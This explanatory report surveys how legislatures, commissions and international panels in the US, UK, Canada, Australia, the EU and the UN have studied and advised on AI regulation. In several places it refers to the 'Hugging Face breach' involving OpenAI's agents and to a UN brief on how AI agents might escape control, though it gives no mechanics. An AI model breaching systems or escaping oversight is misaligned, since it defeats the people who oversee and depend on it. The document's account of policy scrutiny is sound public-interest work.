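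The first forum drew more than 65 senators, who listened to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others but could not ask questions. When Schumer asked the guests whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, they all raised their hands, which did not commit them to any particular rules. At the second forum, guests argued about how much regulation would be reasonable, the question senators needed to settle.

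Senators' interest fell off quickly. Only two senators besides the hosts came to any part of the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, and five came to the ninth, on national security. Time was also short. At the fourth forum, 16 guests shared two hours, or seven and a half minutes each if no senator had spoken. Dominique Harrison, a consultant on racial equity, told Miller that she never got a chance to raise her hand again. Others said the format let people talk more freely than at a hearing, though the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI reportedly got a lot of the time.

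In November 2023 Schumer promised legislation within "months, not days, not years". On May 15, 2024, he and three other senators released a 31-page roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The four senators called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI work, citing NSCAI for the figure. They left most other subjects, including the risks of the most capable models, as questions for the Senate's committees to consider, eight months after Schumer had bypassed those committees because hearings were too slow.

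The committees did little with the roadmap. On the day it came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, including a ban on deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates that Amy Klobuchar had introduced two months before the forum on elections. The full Senate never passed any of the three. Republicans won the Senate that November, so Schumer lost the power to schedule votes.

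The forums probably taught some senators about AI. Young said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little the guests had disagreed over the government's role. But no one can read a transcript to see which claims the senators heard or who disputed those claims, so the forums gave later committees much less to use than nine ordinary hearings would have.

### The House task force

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each named 12 representatives to a House task force on AI. Its chairman was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence who had founded a video game studio. The co-chair, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, had studied computer science. Over the next ten months, the members consulted business leaders, officials, technical experts and academics.

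The House task force published its report on December 17, 2024. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) counts 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters and describes the report as similar to the Senate roadmap. The members first asked whether AI had created a new problem or whether existing law already covered it. They generally preferred that existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields and that Congress move in small steps. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the report's main concern as the global race for leadership in AI.

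Obernolte insisted that "something needs to be done", but Congress had only a few working days left and he could not say what would happen to the task force, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. The task force ended with that Congress in January 2025, and no law enacted its recommendations as a package.

The task force's 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats produced a report they could all accept, but it left the hardest choices for later. For example, it recommended further study of whether federal law should override state AI laws. By 2026 Obernolte had drafted a bill to suspend state laws for three years, while Lieu was calling for a kill switch. Their joint report had not committed either of them to the other's position. It may still have helped a little, because both parties now had members who knew the subject and one another, but the published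 record doesn't show how much.

### The commission that Congress did not create

Lieu had originally wanted outside experts to do this work. In June 2023 he introduced the National AI Commission Act with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, backed it in the Senate. The bill would have created a 20-member commission, with each party choosing ten. Members would have come from computer science, civil society, industry and labor, and government, including people with experience in national security.

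The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had examined how to advance AI for defense. The commission proposed by Representative Ted Lieu would have reviewed how the United States regulates AI, recommended any new agency needed, and proposed rules that became stricter as the risk increased. It would have delivered an interim report after six months, a final report after one year, and a follow-up after two years.

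Lieu's bill to create an AI commission went to the House Science Committee, which never voted on it, and it expired in January 2025. The reasons have to be inferred, but the most likely is competition from other AI efforts in Congress. Schumer announced his forums the day after Lieu introduced the bill, and senators used them to discuss AI for the rest of 2023. The House task force, with Lieu as co-chair, then took over much of the commission's job. Party leaders could set up a task force by announcing it, while a commission needed a law, money and 20 appointments. The bill also lost two sponsors when Buck resigned from Congress in March 2024 and Eshoo retired at the end of the year.

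No AI disaster had made the idea urgent, either. Congress took more than a year after the attacks to create the 9/11 Commission, so it is not surprising that a proposal for a commission on mostly future dangers failed. The Hugging Face breach gave supporters of a new body an incident to cite, and they revived the idea.

### How California got a law within a year

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where a model was used.

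When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that three people would advise him on rules for frontier models, the most capable ones. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley. About 20 other researchers helped them write the report.

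The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments for three weeks and released the final version on June 17. It held no hearings and relied mainly on published research and on case studies of older industries, including tobacco, where companies had known more about the danger of their products than they told the public. The group concluded that governments need ways to find out what AI companies know, and most of its recommendations address that need.

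| Working group's advice | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Make companies disclose safety practices and testing | The largest developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Set up a system for reporting incidents | Developers report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety risks |
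| Encourage assessment by outsiders | The largest developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not hire any |
| Choose thresholds carefully and keep them up to date | The main duties apply above a set amount of training computation and $500 million in annual revenue; a state department reviews the definitions every year |

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added the requirements on transparency and incidents and cited the working group. An intermediate version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. They also used a company's revenue as a threshold, although the working group had been doubtful about rules based on developer size. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day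 after his veto.

#### What California had that Washington lacked

The group was small, and its three leaders, who did not represent political parties, could agree on a text among themselves. The House task force needed a text that 24 politicians from both parties would endorse. NSCAI, a larger group, also reached unanimous agreement, but it took two years of meetings, and its advice was less demanding of companies.

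Its mandate was also narrower, since Newsom had asked about only one class of models. The House task force covered farming, health care, intellectual property and a dozen other subjects and made 89 recommendations, so even a legislator who liked its report had to decide which to start with.

California's expert report was written mainly for Governor Newsom, who could also veto any bill based on it. He had vetoed SB 1047 and promised something better, which made it awkward for him to reject advice from experts he had chosen. In Congress, Schumer could schedule a Senate vote but could not secure the support of the House or the president, and the House task force had no comparable backer after its report came out.

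The most important factor was probably that a bill already existed. Wiener knew how to draft AI rules, a majority of legislators had voted for stricter ones the year before, and SB 53 was moving through the legislature when the report came out. The working group needed to supply a version the governor would sign, and hardly anyone still had to be persuaded that the state should act. The annual defense act gave NSCAI a similar advantage, while the Senate forums and the House task force had no pending bill that could take up their advice.

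This makes the California group less of a success for expert advice than the dates suggest. Without the veto, the state would have had a stricter law a year earlier. The governor had a finished bill on his desk, so the accusation that commissions delay decisions fits this case well. Newsom's defenders could reply that the report made the law better and easier to accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after giving SB 1047 only lukewarm support. But industry would naturally find a law without audits easier to accept, so its support does not show that the law is better at preventing disasters.

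### Did industry capture these bodies?

Critics say that companies captured these bodies and steered advice that was supposed to serve the public. The simplest evidence is that four of NSCAI's 15 commissioners worked for Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle. With Schmidt, the share is a third, and it is higher still if one includes Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, and Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves the intelligence agencies. Both parties nominated commissioners from industry. According to NSCAI, Republican committee chairmen nominated Schmidt, Catz and Jassy, a Democrat nominated Horvitz, and Trump's defense secretary nominated Moore.

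Industry's share was larger at the Senate forums. About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were prominent figures from technology companies. After six forums, Miller counted 44 people from industry among 108 guests, or 41 percent, along with nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. By comparison, Ban and colleagues found that companies, trade associations and farm groups supplied 17 percent of congressional witnesses between 1960 and 2018. Miller judged the ninth forum the least balanced. Only two civil liberties groups and one union were there to question the many technology and defense companies that wanted the government to spend more on AI, and Schumer put his first questions to Schmidt.

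Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* quoted Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, complaining before the first forum that companies could lobby "without anybody to push back against them". Heinrich replied that the hosts were committed to hearing a range of views. The later forums partly support his claim. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum led or represented unions, and the only person besides Schmidt to attend two forums came from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. But far fewer senators came to hear them than had come to the first forum, which Musk and Zuckerberg attended.

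#### Schmidt's investments

In a letter to the defense secretary, Warren (2022) argued that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because the commission he led wanted much more federal money for AI while he and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture capital firm had backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while he was chair. It had also backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for work worth "up to $950 million". That figure was the ceiling on a contract that let dozens of companies compete for orders but guaranteed none of them anything close to that amount.

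CNBC (2022), which had reported on the investments, found no indication that Schmidt had broken ethics rules or the law. His spokesperson told WIRED for *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021) that he had filed the required paperwork and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed it. The form ran to 38 pages, according to records EPIC obtained through its lawsuit. So most people reading the commission's advice did not know about his finances, although the government did.

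Both sides can be right because the law is narrow. Temporary federal advisers may not work on a "particular matter" that affects their own finances, such as a contract with a company they own. The ban probably doesn't cover a general call to spend more on AI, even if it raises the value of many of an adviser's investments. Schmidt said the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". If that is true, it is the best evidence of the commission's influence and the best reason to worry about its chairman's investments.

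Still, nobody has shown that people from the companies changed the outcome. NSCAI's vote was unanimous, so the eight commissioners other than Schmidt, Louie, Darby and the four company employees also supported the report. Horvitz told WIRED that he had found all the commissioners "deeply committed to the mission", whatever their affiliation. The House task force had no company employees among its members and still put innovation first. Competition with China and the desire for economic growth would have pushed any such body in that direction.

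#### Whether the experts are all in the companies

The usual defense of these appointments is that the companies employ the people who understand AI. Schmidt made this argument in May 2023, saying, "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that Schmidt wanted the companies to agree on limits among themselves.

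He was right that some knowledge exists only inside the companies. METR could not have reconstructed the Hugging Face breach without OpenAI's transcripts. But outsiders understood the transcripts once they had access, which weakens the claim that only industry can. The Kemeny Commission, which had one nuclear engineer among its 12 members, explained the accident at Three Mile Island. A panel can also question company experts without giving them a vote on the recommendations.

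Experts can also have a financial interest in the questions they are asked. At the Senate's eighth forum, Schumer asked each guest for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell told Miller that the guests who answered zero matched "almost perfectly" those with a financial interest. This is one participant's account of a private meeting, and Russell had strong views of his own. Guests from Anthropic and OpenAI worked for companies whose leaders had publicly warned of extinction, so the industry was not united.

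Appointing academics does not rule out conflicts of interest, because many leading AI academics also have companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by 17 researchers who had called for policy based on scientific evidence, and found that five had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. One of the five was Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs and helped lead the California group. World Labs was much too small for SB 53's main duties to apply, so she had little direct stake in that law. Still, readers of the article or the California group's report would want to know about the company, and each document could have disclosed it in a sentence.

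## Parliamentary inquiries into AI outside the United States

In Britain, Canada and Australia, ministers normally have to reply in writing when a parliamentary committee reports on an inquiry. Nobody in the US government had to answer the House task force's 89 recommendations on AI. Committees in all three countries, and in the European Parliament, have studied AI since 2020. Governments have often agreed with the committees about how much is at stake, but less often that new laws are needed.

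### From terms of reference to a government reply

An inquiry starts with a fixed question. In June 2023, for example, the human resources committee of the House of Commons of Canada adopted a motion to study how AI would affect the workforce. The motion listed the groups of workers to consider, required at least five meetings and specified some of the ministers and officials to invite.

The committee then usually publishes a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. This lets people put arguments to the members without being invited, whereas in Congress the chair decides who testifies. Oral sessions follow, without the five-minute turns of a House hearing. The members then meet in private to agree on a report, usually starting from a draft by the chair and staff. In Britain, the published minutes record any votes.

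Party control is also looser in Britain. The parties divide the chairs of Commons committees among themselves, so opposition members hold some of them, and MPs elect most chairs by secret ballot. Committees can summon witnesses, but in practice Parliament no longer punishes people who refuse. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before British MPs in 2018.

| Body that reports | Who replies | Normal deadline | Basis of the duty |
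|---|---|---|---|
| British select committee | The government | Two months | Convention |
| Canadian House of Commons committee | The government, if the committee asks | 120 days | The chamber's standing orders |
| Australian Senate committee | The government | Three months | A Senate resolution and a government promise |
| European Parliament, after a full vote | The European Commission | Three months | An agreement between the two institutions |

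None of these rules carries a penalty for a late or empty answer, and none requires a company to answer anything.

### The Lords inquiry into large language models

On July 7, 2023, the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, Britain's unelected second chamber, opened an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It examined what Britain should do about them over the next one to three years. Tina Stowell, a Conservative, chaired the inquiry. The resulting report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), lists a bishop and a former head of the BBC among the committee's members.

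The call for evidence ran from July to September, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the trade association techUK. The committee received more than 900 pages of written evidence and heard 41 expert witnesses. OpenAI's submission (number 113) attracted the most attention because the company wrote that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material, an admission that creative industries have quoted ever since.

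The committee reported on February 2, 2024, with ten core recommendations. Members wanted the government to pay more attention to AI's economic opportunities, expand computing power and skills, and make competition in the AI market an explicit policy aim. They asked for stronger regulators and safeguards against companies' influence over officials. They also wanted the government to resolve the copyright dispute in a way that protected rights holders, with new legislation if necessary. For the riskiest models, they called for mandatory safety tests. They also called for an agreed set of warning signs for catastrophes, which they considered unlikely within three years.

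Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, sent the government's reply on April 17, about two weeks late. Donelan (2024) agreed with the committee that language models would bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. Stowell (2024) welcomed the agreement on "the stakes, trends and overarching approach" but was much less happy with the government's plans.

Ministers had set out most of their policy in a paper on AI regulation four days after the committee reported. They gave regulators £10 million to build expertise, which partly met one recommendation. But they left safety tests voluntary and put off binding rules until they understood the risks better. Talks on a voluntary copyright code had just failed, and ministers offered no law in its place. Stowell called their record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government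 must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*, and asked again for competition to be an explicit objective. In a second letter, on May 16, Donelan (2024) defended the government's approach as balanced.

Six days later the prime minister called an election, which the Conservatives lost. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the November 21 debate on the report, in which a Labour minister had to account for a policy he had not made. The next month the new government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, a position further from the committee's than Donelan's had been.

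### The Commons inquiry into AI safety and security

The most substantial recent inquiry to take evidence on loss of control moved much faster. It began with letters about OpenAI's agents. On September 4, 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face breach. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how Matt Clifford could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds AI research. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the minister on September 16. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any.

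Byrne's committee has 11 members, seven of them from the governing party. Its inquiry opened with the October 13 session at which Kokotajlo and then the companies testified. Senior officials and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, followed them. Byrne said afterward that officials had admitted the government did not know how or when it would act. The UK Parliament announced that the inquiry would stay open indefinitely, with short reports and a separate call for evidence on each question.

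The members agreed on their first report four weeks after that session and published it on November 18, while the Lords had taken almost seven months. They also drew on evidence from an April hearing, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). They were faster partly because they did not start with a general call for evidence, but this gave people they had not thought to consult less chance to correct them.

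The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) acknowledges that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most capable models. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, so it may not see a model before release or learn about an incident, and it has no power to act if it disagrees with a company about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps and recommends ways to close each. It also suggests five approaches that could work together: laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

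The members presented this as a policy for growth. They cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labor productivity, and argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. That argument suits ministers who care about growth, but the fast adoption of chatbots suggests that many people will use AI without trusting it much. The committee openly acknowledged a harder problem, that American and Chinese companies develop most of the best models outside British jurisdiction. It has asked for evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue in 2027, when it leads the G20 group of large economies.

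Twelve days after the report was published, Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed its subject, without formally responding to the report, before the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the prime minister. He announced four principles for international agreement and a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The table compares the ten gaps identified in the report with the Prime Minister's Office's account of the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

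| Gap the committee identified | Government statement of November 30 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | New international standards to discuss |
| Legal powers to get access to models | An offer to evaluate models, but no new powers |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Supported as a principle |
| Controls on training and on use inside the company | A principle that people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in |
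| Safety evidence before release | Nothing specific |
| Mandatory incident reports | Developers should report quickly; no new legal duty on them |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | Nothing specific |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights | A general aim of keeping AI from bad actors |
| Liability and compensation | Nothing specific |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing specific |

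Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, told Prime Minister Burnham that his principles echoed many of the committee's. They did, but Burnham gave other reasons for speaking when he did. The AI Security Institute had just warned him that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. He had also talked to the heads of AI companies, and organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The committee may have influenced what he said, but these events better explain the timing. The government's formal reply is due by January 18, 2027, and will have to deal with the gaps he did not address.

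### Other inquiries in Britain, Australia and the European Union

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had examined some of these issues earlier. In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee set out 12 challenges for policy and urged ministers to introduce an AI bill that autumn, but they did not. It published its final report in May 2024, after the prime minister had called the election, and so addressed it to whoever won. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that members had learned that the government's testing institute could not access some developers' models, and that they wanted the next government to name those developers. In July 2024, Labour promised binding requirements for the most powerful models. More than two years later, Byrne's committee still listed access to models as a gap.

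In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on present harms such as sexualized deepfakes and biased profiling of prisoners. It criticized developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. Its 20 recommendations include a duty of due diligence for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to Rijo (*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, was separately proposing a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers supported the ban, but the government told Stan that it was not the right approach (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

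The Australian Senate created its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. The committee received more than 200 submissions and made 13 recommendations that November. It mainly proposed a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy, which would explicitly list general-purpose models as high-risk. The two opposition Coalition members dissented, partly because they feared the rules would hold back jobs and productivity. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws rather than a new one.

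The European Parliament's special committee on AI worked from September 2020 to March 2022. It had 33 members and no power to write legislation. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act while the committee was still taking evidence. Parliament endorsed the committee's report by 495 votes to 34 in May 2022. The committee's clearest contribution was probably preparing people to negotiate the act, since its chairman, Dragoș Tudorache, became one of the two members who led Parliament's work on it.

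### Canada's many studies

At least six Canadian parliamentary committees have studied AI. One, the House of Commons ethics committee, reported on facial recognition and AI in October 2022. Two years later, an MP complained in a speech attacking the government that it had not carried out any of the report's recommendations (openparliament.ca, 2024). The MP expected ministers to cite their AI and privacy bill in reply. That bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

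The same committee began a broader study of AI in September 2025. It heard from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2025), and later from Max Tegmark. On December 1 another witness asked Canada to recognize superintelligence as a security threat, negotiate an international ban and prevent its development at home. A Senate committee heard a similar appeal in April 2026, according to The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026).

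Other Canadian committees looked at smaller parts of the subject. CFJC Today's *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says* (2026) reported that the heritage committee wanted labels on AI-generated content. The Senate's human rights committee studied work and inequality from February to May 2026. The Commons industry committee finished its hearings on June 16, Giuliani (2026) noted, and the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology has until December 31 to report. None of these committees is responsible for examining the dangers of the most capable models. Legree's *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (2026) reported that members of several parties are now interested in a permanent committee on AI.

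### Whether an obligatory reply makes a difference

The best figures on how often governments accept committee recommendations predate the AI inquiries. The political scientists Meg Russell and Meghan Benton tracked recommendations that seven House of Commons committees made between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40 percent of them and carried out a similar share. Recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded about a third of the time. Committees and governments have completed too few exchanges on AI to calculate a useful rate.

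Ministers might have adopted many of the same proposals without a duty to reply, so these figures do not measure its effect. Committees often recommend things a department already plans to do, and a department can accept a recommendation by describing work already under way. Comparing Canadian committees that request a reply with those that do not could be a better test, though committees probably request one when they care most about the result.

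The Lords case suggests that a duty to reply has a modest effect. Donelan had to state a position on copyright and competition, which Stowell could then challenge in public. No one had to reply to the US Senate's AI roadmap, so it is harder to tell which of its proposals the government rejected and why. But the Lords committee did not get the mandatory safety tests it wanted, and the ministers who had answered it lost office in the election soon afterwards.

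A government reply also does little to reveal facts that only companies know. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the new principles, he pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. Byrne's committee plans to track promises by both companies and ministers, and to call people back about unanswered questions. That could put more pressure on both groups than a single reply after two months, provided the members stay interested and the companies keep attending.

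## How international scientific panels on AI are appointed and write their reports

Nearly all the leading AI models come from companies in the United States and China, but a parliamentary committee advises only one government. Since 2023, governments have set up two international panels to give all governments the same account of the evidence on AI. Neither panel can summon witnesses or recommend policies. Commentators usually compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments must approve part of what its scientists write.

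### How governments approve a climate report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and unpaid scientists write its reports. Under its formal procedures (IPCC, 2018), governments and other organizations nominate authors after a meeting to plan the outline, and an elected bureau selects them. Outside experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The National Academies' *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, an older text of the rules, normally allows eight weeks for the expert review.

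At the end, governments "accept" the full report, which can run to thousands of pages. According to the IPCC (2024), this means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing it line by line. For the short Summary for Policymakers, the part most officials read, delegates and authors go through the text together, sentence by sentence, until no government objects. The authors can refuse a change that the underlying chapters do not support. They may also have to edit the chapters afterward to match the summary, and must list those edits in writing.

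In March 2023 delegates spent a week on one such summary and finished on a Sunday night, the day before its release. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened it. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international climate agreements, complained that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the text on that subject from that year's summary. Yet the summaries generally get longer during government review, by 17 to 53 percent in recent assessment reports.

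John Houghton, a former leader of the IPCC, wrote in 2007 that no government had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) reports that social scientists have increasingly disputed this. It also explains that the IPCC tolerates the process because governments that have negotiated a text feel they own it. By convention, nobody can then reopen the approved statements in the UN climate talks.

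Governments can approve a report's summary and still decline to endorse the report later. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary by consensus.

The process is also slow, and governments now disagree about the schedule. Some want the next main reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want more time to examine the drafts. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments did not settle the schedule at a meeting that year and agreed only on how to keep work going through 2026.

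### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, he and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026.

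The original rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair decides what the report covers, chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one adviser, as could the United Nations. The European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later did so too. The advisers comment on drafts. If they cannot agree, the chair decides, and an adviser who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. That right matters because the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has strong and well-known views on the dangers of AI. The rules also require the writers to explain where experts disagree and why.

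More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Specialists checked early drafts, then a combined draft went to the countries' nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers accepted comments "where appropriate", so a company or government could object to a passage but not block it.

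The 2026 edition also has a narrower subject. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models, while the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues said they wanted to complement the new UN panel, which has a broader mandate.

#### Who backed the 2026 edition

The list of nominating governments for the second edition has 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, although news coverage described the edition as having the backing of 30 countries. The 29 include China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States nominated an adviser for the first edition but is not on the list for the second, which Bengio confirmed it had declined to support.

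"Backing" also overstates the governments' role. Each nominated someone who could comment on drafts, and under the disclaimer the report does not necessarily represent their views. Britain did more than the others. Its AI Security Institute shared the administrative work with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and India's technology minister each wrote a foreword.

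The US government had no adviser on the report, but the work went ahead, and American researchers helped write it and American companies reviewed it. Without an adviser, the government had less reason to read or defend the report, even though it regulates most of the companies whose models the report covers.

### How the UN panel got its members

The Secretary-General's advisers on AI proposed a permanent scientific panel in 2024, and governments promised to create one that September. They then had to agree on how much control to keep over the panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Oweke), a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries recalls that the bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from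 large technology companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could review the panel's report and add footnotes, but governments did not adopt it.

The General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 without a vote on August 26, 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets these conditions:

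- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.
- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so if appointed.
- Members write one report a year, plus briefs when they see a need, by synthesizing existing research. They stay out of military AI and do not prescribe policy.

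An open call that autumn brought in more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men.

The Assembly normally makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one on February 12, 2026. Its delegate called the AI panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also objected to a selection that the Trump administration saw as "nontransparent" and warned that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies, the Inquirer reported.

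The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Because members do not represent their governments, the panel could include two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, despite the US vote. It also has two Chinese members.

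The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. On March 3 the members elected Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

#### Rules the members had to write themselves

At the IPCC, governments decide how authors handle evidence, conflicts of interest and disagreements. The UN resolution left nearly all of these decisions to the AI panel. Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on their procedures and publish them.

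Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI stated that their first report represented a "broad consensus" and that none of them had to endorse every point, but they did not explain what counts as consensus. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that this obscured disagreements the panel was supposed to document. They also asked how members had chosen which risks to emphasize. Dignum had served on the advisory group that proposed the panel.

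Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor with roots in the technology industry, supported the panel's work. The panel's report omits the amounts and conditions of this support, as well as members' individual declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. That is a smaller share than on the US National Security Commission on AI. Still, the members had to disclose their interests to be nominated, so publishing the forms would take little effort.

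### A report in four months and a brief in two

The General Assembly wanted a report for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The panel published one on July 1, just under four months after its first meeting. The members had met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 virtual meetings. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report and took instructions on content only from the panel. The members called the report preliminary and plan to publish their first comprehensive one in 2027.

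In it they promised shorter briefs on pressing issues and mentioned possible subjects, including the environment and child safety. OpenAI's disclosure three weeks later changed their priorities. They published the brief on the Hugging Face breach on September 21, two months after OpenAI acknowledged its part.

| | Preliminary report | Brief on the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 1, 2026 | September 21, 2026 |
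| Starting point | First meeting, March 3 | OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 |
| Time taken | Just under four months | Two months |
| Subject | AI's benefits and risks in seven areas | One incident and how AI agents might escape control |
| Occasion | Global Dialogue in Geneva | Meeting of world leaders in New York |
| Status | Preliminary, with a full report due in 2027 | Unedited advance version, to be updated |

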